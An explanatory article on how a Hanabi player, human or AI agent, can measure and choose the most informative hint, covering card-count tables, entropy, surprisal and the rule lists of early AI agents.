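# Choosing the most informative hint in Hanabi and similar cooperative games, and why it often makes a poor partner

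## What does a hint tell a player who cannot see their own cards?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that they can see their partners' hands but not their own. The players share one score, and they can tell a partner about that partner's cards only by spending a scarce token on a hint. Researchers have used the game since the mid-2010s to test how well artificial players cooperate. One simple strategy for these players is to give whichever hint carries the most new information about the partner's hand. Judging this strategy requires knowing what a hint conveys, which the rules of the game define exactly.

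### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, yellow, green, blue and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a game of two or three players, and four cards in a game of four or five. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. It starts with eight hint tokens and three lives, and on every turn a player must give a hint, discard a card or play one.

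Giving a hint uses a token. Discarding a card regains one, though players may not discard while they have all eight. A played card stays on the table if it continues its colour's stack; otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. Completing a stack with its 5 regains a token. After a discard or a play, the player draws a replacement, again without looking at it. The game ends when the team loses its third life, when it completes all five stacks, or when everyone has had one more turn after somebody draws the last card. Each card on the stacks is worth a point, for a maximum of 25.

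Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in how they score a team that loses its third life. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark for AI, follows the published rules and gives such a team zero, but notes that much earlier research counted the cards played up to that point. The difference can be large. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari report that 2,040 recorded games between people and AI partners averaged 7.2 points when losing the third life meant a score of zero, and 12.1 when the cards already played still counted.

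Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. It starts with eight hint tokens and can earn four more by completing stacks (completing the fifth ends the game). The rest come from discards. Of the 50 cards, 25 are surplus, and with two players at least eight of those are still in somebody's hand when the deck runs out, which leaves at most 17 useful discards. Telling a player both the colour and the rank of a card normally takes two hints, and there are 25 cards to play. Even though one hint can point to several cards, there are too few tokens to give full information about all 25.

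### Literal content

A hint names one colour or one rank and points to all of the partner's cards that match it, so the giver cannot point to one green card and leave out another. The cards pointed to are called touched cards. In the *Glossary* of H-Group, a community of players with its own written conventions, "touched" and "clued" mean the same thing.

Because the giver has to point to every matching card, a hint also carries information about the cards it does not touch. If Ann tells Ben that his first and third cards are red, Ben learns that his second, fourth and fifth cards are not. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) calls these two kinds of information positive and negative identification. Together they make up the hint's literal content. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018)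 notes that this content would mean just as much if a random agent had given the hint. Players also have conventions for working out why Ann chose red, but the answer is not part of the literal content.

Most researchers use a version of the game in which a hint must touch at least one card, so Ann can choose from all ten colours and ranks only if Ben's five cards show every one of them. The French rulebook from Cocktail Games (2016) also allows hints that touch no cards, and gives "you have no white cards" as an example. Eger and colleagues point out that such a hint would be informative, since it rules out a colour for the whole hand, but their agent is not allowed to give it.

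Because of this restriction, even a random hint carries a little information beyond its literal content. A hand with two colours and two ranks allows four different hints, while a hand with five colours and four ranks allows nine. If both contain red, a giver who picks at random among the legal hints is more likely to name red for the first hand. Fukushima and colleagues simulated such givers and found that plays failed between 0.10 and 0.53 percentage points less often than predicted from literal content alone, a difference small enough to ignore for most purposes.

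### The table of candidates

A card has one of 25 identities (a colour and a rank), and the usual way to store what a player knows about it is a table with a cell for each identity. Eger and colleagues fill each cell with the number of copies still unaccounted for, which at the start is 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 for ranks 1 to 5 of each colour. Each copy the player can see in the partner's hand, on a stack or in the discard pile lowers its cell by one. A hint sets the cells for the identities it rules out to zero.

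Suppose Ann and Ben have just begun a two-player game, and Ben can see that Ann holds a red 1, a red 3, a blue 2, a green 4 and the white 5. His table, the same for each of his five cards, looks like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Yellow | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| White | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

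That leaves 45 unseen copies and 24 candidate identities, since the white 5 is ruled out. Ben holds a red 1, a blue 4, a red 4, a yellow 1 and a green 3, in that order. Ann hints red, which tells Ben that his first and third cards are red and the other three are not. Ben uses his turn to give Ann a hint, so no cards move. Ann then hints 1, which tells him that his first and fourth cards are 1s and the other three are not.

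| Ben's card | After "red" | After "red" and "1" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 candidates (8 copies) | red 1 |
| Second | 19 candidates (37 copies) | 15 candidates (25 copies) |
| Third | 5 candidates (8 copies) | red 2, 3, 4 or 5 (6 copies) |
| Fourth | 19 candidates (37 copies) | a 1 in any colour but red (12 copies) |
| Fifth | 19 candidates (37 copies) | 15 candidates (25 copies) |

Together, the two hints leave only one possible identity for the first card. A hint that did not touch the fourth card helped narrow down what it could be.

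Ann cannot reproduce Ben's table exactly, because Ben has subtracted her cards and she does not know what they are. Players can instead use a public table, which subtracts only the played and discarded cards, so everyone can compute the same one. Foerster and colleagues use a public table as the starting point for their agent. In one set-up in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) gave language models something similar, a written list of the colours and ranks that each card could still have. The list reflected only hints, so the models had to allow for discards themselves.

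### Playable, useless and expendable cards

Ben needs to know what to do with a card more than he needs to know what it is. A card is playable if it comes next on its colour's stack. It is useless if the team no longer needs it, like a second red 1 once the red stack has begun. Eger and colleagues call a card expendable if another copy is still in the deck or in somebody's hand, so that discarding it does not necessarily lower the best possible score. A 5 that is still needed is never expendable. Losing both copies of a low card is worse than losing a 5. If both green 2s are in the discard pile, nobody can play any green card above the 1, and the team loses four points.

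A card's use depends on the state of the stacks, and a player can know how to use a card without knowing its identity. After Ann's two hints, Ben's third and fourth cards each have four candidates. Every candidate for the fourth card is a 1 whose stack is empty, so he can play it safely without knowing its colour. None of the candidates for the third card is playable yet. A shorter list of candidates does not always bring a player closer to a safe play. Before any hint, Ben's first card had a 14 in 45 chance (31%) of being a 1 and therefore playable. The red hint cut its candidates from 24 to 5 but lowered that chance to 2 in 8 (25%).

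### From single cards to whole hands

A player can turn a table of unseen copies into probabilities by dividing the count in each open cell by the total of the open cells. Fukushima and colleagues give a mid-game example in which hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, and the player can see one further copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Eight copies remain: one each of red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and the blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s are playable, so playing the card would fail with probability 5/8.

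This calculation ignores the rest of the hand. That is harmless in the example, where the other cards carry no hints, but it can easily give a wrong answer. Suppose Ben now plays his fourth card, the yellow 1, and draws a new one. He can see one more card than before, which leaves 44 unseen copies, and his table lists two of them as red 1s. The per-card chance that the new card is a red 1 is therefore 2/44, or 4.5%. But Ben knows that his first card is one of those two copies and that his other three old cards are not 1s. The new card must be one of the remaining 40 copies, only one of which is a red 1, so the correct chance is 2.5%.

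The exact method counts whole hands instead of cards. List every way of assigning identities to the cards in the hand that respects all the hints. Weight each assignment by the number of ways the unseen copies could have produced it. The probability of a hand is its share of the total weight. In symbols, let $x$ be an assignment, $m_v$ the number of unseen copies of identity $v$, and $n_v(x)$ the number of cards to which $x$ gives that identity. Then

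$$P(x)=\frac{W(x)}{\sum_{x'}W(x')},\qquad W(x)=\prod_{v}m_v(m_v-1)\cdots(m_v-n_v(x)+1),$$

where $x'$ runs over all the assignments that the hints allow, and an identity that $x$ does not use contributes a factor of 1. With two unseen red 1s, a hand containing one of them gets a factor of 2, a hand containing both gets $2\times1$, and a hand containing three gets $2\times1\times0=0$, which removes it. The chance that a given card would fail is the share of weight belonging to hands in which it is not playable. Hints about cards that have since left the hand drop out of the calculation, because those cards lie face up.

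Fukushima and colleagues, whose formula this is, checked how much the shortcut matters. Across 9,017 plays by people partnered mostly with other people, the per-card and exact failure probabilities differed on 17.3% of plays. Where they differed, the gap averaged 12.3 percentage points, and the per-card figure was usually too high. In simulated games among rule-based agents, they differed on only 4.0% of plays. The exact calculation took under 300 microseconds a play, so a player thinking about their own five cards has little reason to avoid it.

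Keeping track of both hands from public information alone is harder. Foerster and colleagues count $6.2\times10^{13}$ possible pairs of hands at the start of a two-player game, so they instead use ten tables of 25 cells, one for each card. To correct the tables, they subtract from each cell the expected number of copies in all the other card positions, recompute the probabilities, and repeat. For Ben's new card, this subtracts one red 1 and four copies in all, which gives 1/40 again, though in general the result is only approximate. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) uses a cruder shortcut, in which the agent samples hands by drawing each card independently, as if it went back into the deck before the next draw.

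A literal receiver is a player who relies only on the exact distribution. Entropy and the other measures of how much a hint tells such a player all compare the distribution before the hint with the distribution after it.

### Self-play and cross-play

How well a way of hinting works depends on who receives the hints, so a score means little without the partner's name beside it. In self-play an agent's partner is a copy of itself. In cross-play the partner is an agent that somebody developed separately, or at least trained separately. Write $J(a,b)$ for the average score when agent $a$ takes the first seat and agent $b$ the second. The self-play score of $a$ is $J(a,a)$, and the cross-play score of the pair, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it, averages over the two seatings:

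$$\mathrm{XP}(a,b)=\tfrac12\big(J(a,b)+J(b,a)\big).$$

Agents can score much higher in self-play than with different partners. Bard and colleagues trained one learning agent that averaged 22.73 points in two-player self-play, but teams that mixed different learning agents scored only slightly above zero.

Most published cross-play figures come from an easy-to-run version of the test, in which researchers run the same training method several times from different random starting points ("seeds") and pair up the resulting agents. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, justified this by arguing that agents that cannot cooperate with others trained the same way are unlikely to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. But success with similarly trained agents does not guarantee success with unfamiliar ones, so Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding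 Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call a good result necessary but not sufficient. Results from Wolski and colleagues, who built 11 working implementations of one training method for Yokai, another cooperative game, are somewhat reassuring. Agents from different implementations scored 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from the same one. But all the agents shared a training method, which a human partner or another laboratory's agent would not.

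### Which other games pose the same problem

The problem of choosing a hint arises wherever a player's partner can see what the player needs to know in order to act, each hint uses up a limited resource and cannot convey everything, and the two share a score. In most games with hidden cards, the partner cannot see what the player needs to know. Jeon and Kim (2023) observe in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* that players in other games usually lack information about the other players, whereas Hanabi players lack information about themselves that bears directly on their own moves.

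## What can "the most information" mean?

Which hint is most informative can depend on how information is measured. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes artificial players built from short rules. One rule, TellMostInformation, gives whichever hint "reveals the most information", either in total or counting only what is new. A programmer could implement this rule by counting cards, by counting the identities that a hint rules out, or by using the probability-based measures that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication.

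### Cards touched and new facts

The simplest measure is the number of cards that a hint touches. If Ann names a colour or rank $a$, then

$$T(a)=\text{the number of Ben's cards that match } a.$$

By this measure, repeating a hint is as good as giving it for the first time. The obvious repair is to count only the matches that Ben doesn't yet know about:

$$F(a)=\text{the number of Ben's cards that match } a \text{ without his knowing it}.$$

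Walton-Rivers and colleagues have a looser version of this, a rule called TellUnknown. A player following it tells their partner any fact the partner lacks about any card, without comparing how many such facts each hint would supply.

Suppose Ben holds a red 1, a blue 2, a green 2, a red 3 and a red 4. Ann hinted red before he drew the last two cards, so he knows that the first card is red and that the second and third are not. If Ann hints red again, she touches three cards and gives Ben two new facts, since he already knew the first card was red. If she hints 3, she touches one card and gives him one new fact.

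That count leaves out exclusions. From "3", Ben also learns that his other four cards are not 3s. He knew none of this before, so the hint gives him five new facts in all. "Red" gives him no new exclusions, because he already knew that the second and third cards were not red. Which hint gives more facts therefore depends on whether exclusions count. There is a good case for counting them because, as Walton-Rivers and colleagues note, they can add up over a few turns until a player knows what a card is, or at least that it is playable.

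### Candidates eliminated

Not all facts are equally useful for identifying a card. Learning that a card is red rules out 20 of the 25 identities, while learning that it is not red rules out only five. Van den Bergh (2015), in *Hanabi*, represents what a player knows about a card as its set of candidate identities. If $K_j$ is the set for card $j$ before the hint and $K'_j$ the set after it, the number and the fraction of candidates eliminated are

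$$E(a)=\sum_j\big(|K_j|-|K'_j|\big),\qquad e(a)=\frac{E(a)}{\sum_j|K_j|}.$$

In a five-card hand that has received no hints, a hint that touches $k$ cards eliminates $20k+5(5-k)=25+15k$ of the 125 candidates. For such a hand, ranking hints by candidates eliminated gives the same order as ranking them by cards touched. The two orders can differ once the partner knows something about the cards.

Fukushima and colleagues compute the fraction in two versions, one that sums over the whole hand and one that sums over the touched cards only. On Ben's partly known hand, the two versions disagree:

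| Measure | "Red" | "3" |
|---|---|---|
| Cards touched | 3 | 1 |
| New facts, matches only | 2 | 1 |
| New facts, including exclusions | 2 | 5 |
| Candidates eliminated, whole hand | 40 of 95 (42%) | 34 of 95 (36%) |
| Candidates eliminated, touched cards only | 40 of 55 (73%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

"Red" scores poorly on the touched-card version because it touches a card that Ben already knew was red. "3" touches only one card, but it narrows down what that card could be as much as any first hint could.

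As Fukushima and colleagues point out, neither version measures information in Shannon's sense, because both count every candidate equally, however likely it is. Ruling out a red 1 counts as much as ruling out a red 5, even though the deck has three red 1s and only one red 5.

### Entropy and surprisal

Entropy takes these differences into account. For a belief that gives probability $P(x)$ to each possibility $x$, it is

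$$H(P)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)},$$

measured in bits. If there are $n$ equally likely possibilities, the entropy is $\log_2 n$, so a fair coin has one bit and certainty has none. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) suggests thinking of entropy as the surprise one should expect on learning the truth. It also explains where the logarithm comes from. The probabilities of independent events multiply, but the surprise of seeing both should be the sum of the two surprises, and a logarithm turns products into sums.

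*Combinatorial Information Theory* equates the information gained from an observation with the entropy lost. If $P'$ is Ben's belief after the hint, the drop in entropy is

$$\Delta H=H(P)-H(P').$$

The possibilities can be whole hands, or they can be identities of a single card, in which case the giver adds up the drops for all the cards.

Surprisal measures how unlikely the result of the hint was. Ann chooses which colour or rank to name, but the rules then fix which cards she has to point to. This pattern of touched and untouched cards is the response, $y$, and works like an answer to the question "which of my cards are red?" If Ben's belief before the hint gave that response probability $P(y)$, its surprisal is

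$$S(y)=\log_2\frac{1}{P(y)}=-\log_2P(y).$$

If Ben was certain of a response, it has probability 1 and a surprisal of zero, so surprisal needs no separate rule to exclude facts he already knows.

### One card from a fresh deck

When all 50 cards of the deck are unseen, a card is equally likely to be any of the five colours, so its colour has $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits of entropy. Its rank is a 1 with probability 0.3, a 2, 3 or 4 with probability 0.2 each, and a 5 with probability 0.1, which gives 2.25 bits. Colour and rank are independent in a full deck, so the card's total entropy is 4.57 bits.

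Any hint that touches the card reduces its candidates from 25 to 5. Uncertainty falls by 2.32 bits if the hint gives the colour and by 2.25 bits if it gives the rank, whichever rank it is. Surprisal is higher when fewer of the 50 cards match the hint. Ten are red, 15 are 1s and five are 5s.

If the hint touches another card but not this one, 20 candidates remain. In that case, "red" rules out ten copies, "1" rules out 15, and "5" rules out five.

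| Hint | Touched: entropy drop | Touched: surprisal | Untouched: entropy drop | Untouched: surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any colour | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| "1" | 2.25 | 1.74 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| "2", "3" or "4" | 2.25 | 2.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| "5" | 2.25 | 3.32 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

All these hints tie if we count candidates. For a touched card, the drop in entropy is slightly larger for colour hints, while surprisal ranks "5" well ahead of the rest and "1" last. For an untouched card, surprisal ranks the hints in the opposite order.

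Most hints miss more cards than they touch, so the untouched cards can decide which hint ranks as most informative. Suppose a hint touches one card out of five, and each card comes from its own fresh deck. Adding up the surprisals gives 3.93 bits for "5", 3.80 for "1" and 3.61 for any other hint. Adding up the drops in entropy gives 3.33 bits for "5", 3.43 for "1" and 3.61 for any other hint. The two measures rank the hints in opposite orders, although all the hints tie on cards touched and candidates eliminated.

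### How surprisal and entropy are related

Surprisal looks like a fact about the hint, and the drop in entropy like a fact about Ben's beliefs. But surprisal also measures a change in beliefs, namely how far they have moved. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old:

$$D(P'\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P'(x)\log_2\frac{P'(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Let $x$ stand for a whole hand, and suppose that the hand fixes the response. A literal receiver then drops every hand that would have given a different response and scales up the rest so that their probabilities again add to 1. For each surviving hand, $P'(x)=P(x)/P(y)$. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore $1/P(y)$ for all of them, and

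$$D(P'\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P'(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(y)}=\log_2\frac{1}{P(y)}=S(y).$$

*Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) describes information in terms of the probability an observer can exclude. When an event occurs, the observer excludes all the probability that belonged to its not occurring. If Ben learns that a fresh card is a 5, he excludes 90% of the probability, and each remaining identity, including the true one, becomes ten times as likely. The surprisal is the number of doublings in that tenfold increase, about 3.32.

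The proof works only if every surviving hand becomes more likely by the same factor. That fails if Ben also considers why Ann chose this hint, because she would have had more reason to choose it for some surviving hands than for others. The ban on hints that touch no cards also breaks the condition slightly, since it makes Ann's options depend on Ben's hand.

Averaging the surprisal over all the hands that Ben might hold gives the mutual information between the hand $X$ and the response $Y$, the usual measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The average is

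$$\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{1}{P(y)}=H(Y)=H(Y)-H(Y|X)=I(X;Y).$$

Here $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty about the response for somebody who can see the hand. It is zero because the hand determines the response. Mutual information also equals $H(X)-H(X|Y)$, the average drop in entropy, so surprisal and the drop in entropy have the same average, even though they differ for particular responses. For "5" and a single fresh card, the average surprisal is $0.1\times3.32+0.9\times0.15=0.47$ bits, and the average drop in entropy is $0.1\times2.25+0.9\times0.27=0.47$ bits.

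The difference for a particular response comes from how likely the surviving possibilities were at the start:

$$\Delta H=S(y)-\Big(\sum_x P'(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}-H(P)\Big).$$

The bracket is positive when the possibilities left after the hint were individually less likely than average before it. Each 5 started with a probability of 1 in 50, which is 5.64 bits of surprisal, compared with an average of 4.57 for all cards. That gap of about 1.1 bits is why "5" has a surprisal of 3.32 bits but lowers entropy by only 2.25. If all the possibilities start out equally likely, the bracket is zero and the two measures are equal.

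The same difference shows up when two hints identify a card completely. Entropy falls by 4.57 bits whatever the card is, but the hints' surprisals add up to 5.64 bits for a red 5 and 4.06 for a red 1. Ranking hints by surprisal therefore gives extra credit for revealing rare cards.

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they ask how much a brain cell's activity reveals about a single stimulus. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) compares four measures, including the divergence and the drop in entropy. Of all the ways to split mutual information among individual messages, the divergence is the only one that never goes negative, and the drop in entropy is the only one that always adds up over successive messages. A hint-giver can have both properties, at least with a literal receiver. Each literal hint only excludes more hands, so the surprisal of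 two hints together is the surprisal of the first plus the surprisal of the second given the first.

In Bezzi's example, a cell fires only when a rat is in one part of a track, but its firing rate there varies. If the rate varies enough, that part is the least informative location as measured by the drop in entropy, but the most informative by the other three measures. Bezzi concludes that the right measure depends on what one wants to know.

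### Realised and expected information

"Information gain" has two meanings that can be confused. In statistics and cognitive science, it often means the drop in entropy after one particular observation, which can be negative, while in information theory it means mutual information, an average that cannot be negative. *A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis, 2021) describes an example of the confusion. A colleague asked Gureckis whether information gain must keep shrinking as a learner sees more examples. Gureckis took the question to come down to whether information gain can ever be negative, said no, and then found that this contradicted one of his own papers.

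The average matters to somebody who has to choose a question before knowing the answer. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Shannon's work for scientists who want to compare experiments before running them. Ben would be in the same position if the rules let him ask questions about a fresh card. "Is it a 1?" would give him 0.88 bits on average, "is it red?" 0.72 and "is it a 5?" 0.47, so he should ask whether it is a 1.

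Ann can see the card, so if it is a red 5, she knows that "5" will touch it and that the surprisal will be 3.32 bits. The average for "5" is low because nine cards in ten are not 5s. If she went by averages, she would rank "1" above "5" for every fresh card, even when she could see that it was a 5. She should use the realised figure for the hand in front of her.

The realised figure still depends on Ben's beliefs, which Ann can only approximate, for instance with the public table.

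Gureckis points out that the average information gain is guaranteed not to be negative only if the average uses the receiver's own probabilities. If those probabilities are badly wrong, real observations can leave the receiver less certain even on average. A literal receiver's probabilities are right as long as the shuffle is fair and the partner's choice of hint carries no further meaning. The guarantee doesn't hold for a receiver who applies a convention that the giver doesn't share.

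### How a hint can raise entropy

Suppose Ben believes that a card has one of three identities, with weights 9, 1 and 1. The probabilities are 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11, so the entropy is 0.87 bits. If a hint then rules out the most likely identity, two equally likely candidates remain, and the entropy rises by 0.13 bits to 1 bit.

Ben has learned something important, that his best guess was wrong. The candidates have fallen from three to two, and the surprisal is $\log_2(11/2)=2.46$ bits. Only the drop in entropy gives the hint a negative score. In a passage that Gureckis quotes, Lindley wrote that a surprising result "may result in our being less sure" than before the experiment.

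If the hint had instead confirmed the likely identity, entropy would have fallen by 0.87 bits to zero, while the surprisal would have been only 0.29 bits. The two measures therefore rank the outcomes in opposite orders, although both average 0.68 bits.

Literal beliefs about a Hanabi card are never this lopsided, because no identity has more than three copies, so a hint can raise the card's entropy only slightly. Suppose Ben has seen every card except the three red 1s and one copy of each card ranked 2 to 5. If Ann hints 1 and the hint doesn't touch a card in Ben's hand that no earlier hint has narrowed down, that card's entropy rises from 4.317 to 4.322 bits. A large rise requires beliefs shaped by something other than card counts, such as trust in a convention that turns out not to apply.

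### From one card to the whole hand

Adding up the entropies of single cards can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the deck has run out, and Ben knows that his only two unidentified cards are the green 5 and the white 5, but not which is which. Each card has one bit of entropy, so the per-card total is two bits. But only two hands are possible, and the joint entropy is one bit. If Ann hints green, the per-card total falls by two bits, even though Ben learns only which of the two hands he holds.

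Early in the game, the difference is much smaller. Recall the opening hand in which Ben held a red 1, a blue 4, a red 4, a yellow 1 and a green 3, and could not see 45 of the cards, eight of them red. The probability that "red" touches exactly his first and third cards is

$$\frac{8\times7\times37\times36\times35}{45\times44\times43\times42\times41}=0.0178,$$

so the surprisal for the whole hand is 5.81 bits. Adding up the surprisals of the five cards separately gives 5.83.

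Surprisal also separates hints in this hand that simpler measures score equally. "Red", "4" and "1" each touch two cards, give Ben the same number of new facts and eliminate the same number of candidates, but their surprisals are 5.81, 5.57 and 4.90 bits. Fourteen of the unseen cards are 1s, nine are 4s and eight are red, so Ben was more likely to have 1s in exactly the two positions touched by "1" than red cards in exactly the two touched by "Red".

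### What the measures cost and what they leave out

Ann has at most ten hints to compare for each partner, or 40 in a five-player game, so even a fairly slow calculation is practical. Counting touched cards takes one look at the hand. Counting new facts also requires a record of past hints, and counting candidates requires the set of possible identities for each card. Per-card entropy and surprisal also require the number of unseen copies of each identity, at most 25 numbers per card.

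The joint measures are more demanding, because a hand of five cards has up to $25^5$ possible assignments of identities, or about 9.8 million. Surprisal is the easier of the two. It needs only the total weight of the hands that were possible before the hint and the total weight of those that remain:

$$S(y)=\log_2\frac{\sum_{x\text{ before}}W(x)}{\sum_{x\text{ after}}W(x)},$$

where $W(x)$ is the number of ways the unseen copies can make up hand $x$. Fukushima and colleagues need totals of the same kind for their failure probabilities and get them by dynamic programming, which builds up the sum in stages instead of listing every hand. Joint entropy needs an additional sum, in which each weight is multiplied by its own logarithm.

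| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Cards touched | What the partner already knows, and what the untouched cards reveal |
| New facts | How much each fact narrows down a card |
| Candidates eliminated | How likely each candidate was |
| Drop in entropy, per card | How the cards constrain one another |
| Drop in entropy, joint hand | How far beliefs have moved, if they end up just as uncertain |
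| Surprisal, joint hand | How much uncertainty is left |

None of these measures depends on the stacks on the table. *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023) traces this kind of omission to Shannon, whose theory of message transmission measures messages by their probability, whatever they are about. On the first turn, a touched card taken by itself adds the most surprisal if the hint shows it is a 5, which nobody can play until four other cards are down. It adds the least if the hint shows it is a 1, which Ben could play at once.

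## How does an agent choose the most informative hint?

An agent can find the most informative hint by trying every legal one on a copy of the partner's candidate table:

```
if no hint token is left: stop
best = none
for each partner p:
    for each colour or rank a that appears in p's hand:
        new = copy of p's candidate table
        for each card c in p's hand:
            if c matches a:  keep only the candidates for c that match a
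            otherwise:       remove the candidates for c that match a
        score = difference between the old table and new, by the chosen measure
        if score beats the best so far, or ties and wins the tie-break:
            best = hint a to partner p
compare best with playing or discarding a card
```

The innermost loop performs the update that van den Bergh uses for sets of candidates. The score can be any measure from the previous section. The table must be one the giver can compute, such as the public table.

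Ties are common with the coarser measures, such as the number of cards touched, which can only run from one to five. The agent that won a 2018 Hanabi competition, described in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (Goodman, 2019), breaks ties in favour of the partner who moves next, who can use the information soonest.

### How many options there are

With $p$ players holding $h$ cards each, van den Bergh counts

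$$10(p-1)+2h$$

possible moves: ten colours and ranks to name to each partner, plus $h$ cards to play and $h$ to discard. That makes 20 moves with two players and 48 with five.

This count includes hints that touch no cards. Most researchers don't allow such hints, but the maximum for two players is still 20 moves, because a five-card hand can include all five colours and all five ranks. In a five-player game, each hand has only four cards and so at most four colours and four ranks, which allows at most 32 hints and 40 moves. Goodman gives the maximums for four players as 24 hints and 32 moves.

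Looking ahead takes much more computation than scoring 32 hints. With 40 possible moves per turn, one round of a five-player game has about 100 million possible sequences of moves, before accounting for the unknown cards that players draw. A greedy agent avoids this computation by scoring only the immediate effect of each hint.

### Comparing a hint with a play or a discard

The last line of the pseudocode is harder than it looks. An information score can rank hints against each other, but a play earns points and a discard earns a token, and neither points nor tokens have an obvious value in bits.

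Most early agents avoided this by going down a fixed list of rules and making the first move that any of them allowed. A typical list puts safe plays above hints, so the agent never has to compare the value of a hint with that of a play.

Goodman instead used rules to shorten a search. Nine rules each propose at most one move, and the agent simulates what might follow each proposal and picks the move with the best estimated final score. One rule proposes the hint that gives any partner the most new information, so the agent compares that hint with plays and discards by estimated final score. In four-player games with a tenth of a second per move and random simulated play, considering only the proposed moves raised the average score from 4.3 to 17.4. Goodman did not test the nine rules separately, so the information rule's share of that gain is unknown.

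### Total information and new information

TellMostInformation, a rule from Walton-Rivers and colleagues, has a switch named "New?" that sets whether the rule counts total information or only new information. The 2017 paper does not define the unit of information, so the table below uses two possible units.

In the earlier example, Ben holds a red 1, a blue 2, a green 2, a red 3 and a red 4. He knows from a previous hint that the first card is red and the next two are not. Ann can choose from seven legal hints.

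| Hint | Cards touched | New matches | Candidates eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| "Blue" | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| "Green" | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| "1" | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| "2" | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| "3" | 1 | 1 | 34 |
| "4" | 1 | 1 | 34 |

Counting all touched cards, Ann should say "red". Counting only new matches, "red" and "2" tie. Counting eliminated candidates, "2" wins narrowly.

The last two columns depend on Ann remembering the earlier hint. If she forgot it, she would start from all 125 candidates and calculate that "red" eliminates 70 and "2" only 55. She would choose "red", and part of that hint would repeat what Ben already knew. An agent with no record of past hints can only maximise total information, even if its programmer intended otherwise.

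### What remembering hints is worth

Two agents from Osawa (2015), in *Solving hanabi*, give a rough idea of what this memory is worth. Both play the two-player game, and both remember what they have been told about their own cards. Only one, Outer, also remembers what its partner has been told; the other is named Internal. Walton-Rivers and colleagues rebuilt them as rule lists:

| Order | Internal | Outer |
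|---|---|---|
| 1 | Play a card that is certain to be playable | Same |
| 2 | Discard a card that is certain to be useless | Same |
| 3 | Give a random fact about a playable card | Give a fact the partner lacks about a playable card |
| 4 | Give a random fact about any card | Give a fact the partner lacks about any card |
| 5 | Discard at random | Same |

Internal averaged 10.97 points and Outer 14.53 in the original experiments, and the rebuilt versions averaged 10.12 and 13.83. Each average comes from only 100 games, but individual scores had a standard deviation of about two points, so chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of more than three and a half. For scale, Osawa's *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi* reports 2.20 for random play and 24.6 for players who could see all the cards in both hands. Osawa's version of the game left out the token that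 players regain for completing a stack, so the original and rebuilt scores are not strictly comparable.

Forgetting earlier hints wastes tokens. Suppose the partner has one playable card and needs to know both its colour and its rank before playing it. Outer needs two hints, while Internal needs three on average, because each hint after the first has only an even chance of supplying the missing fact.

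The comparison is limited evidence about the information rule for two reasons. First, memory changes both of Outer's hint rules, so the scores cannot be used to separate the gain from better hints about playable cards from the gain from the fallback in the fourth row. Second, neither agent maximises anything. Outer gives some fact that its partner lacks, without checking whether another hint would supply more. The experiment therefore supports avoiding repetition, which is a much weaker policy than choosing the most informative hint.

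### The van den Bergh agent

The best-known early agent with an information rule comes from van den Bergh's thesis. Its hint rule also appears in a later paper by van den Bergh, Hommelberg and colleagues, *Aspects of the Cooperative Card Game Hanabi*. Walton-Rivers and colleagues rebuilt the agent in 2017, but their list isn't quite the same as the original:

| Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Play the card if it is at least 60% likely to be playable (after two errors, only if certain) | Same |
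| Discard a card that is certain to be useless | Same |
| Hint about a playable card | Same |
| (no rule) | Hint about a useless card |
| Give the hint that touches the most cards | Give the hint with the most information |
| Discard the card most likely to be useless | Same |

The original agent's information rule, whose wording has caused some confusion, was to choose the hint that touched the most cards. The thesis calls this rule "most voluminous" ("most information" is a later name) and explains that a hint about three cards is better than a hint about two. The later paper describes a hint that "gives information on the largest number of cards", and Goodman describes the agent as hinting "about the most cards possible". These descriptions make sense only as a count of touched cards, because every hint also gives information about the untouched cards by ruling out candidates for them.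 The agent did not check whether the partner already knew the fact, and it did not use entropy.

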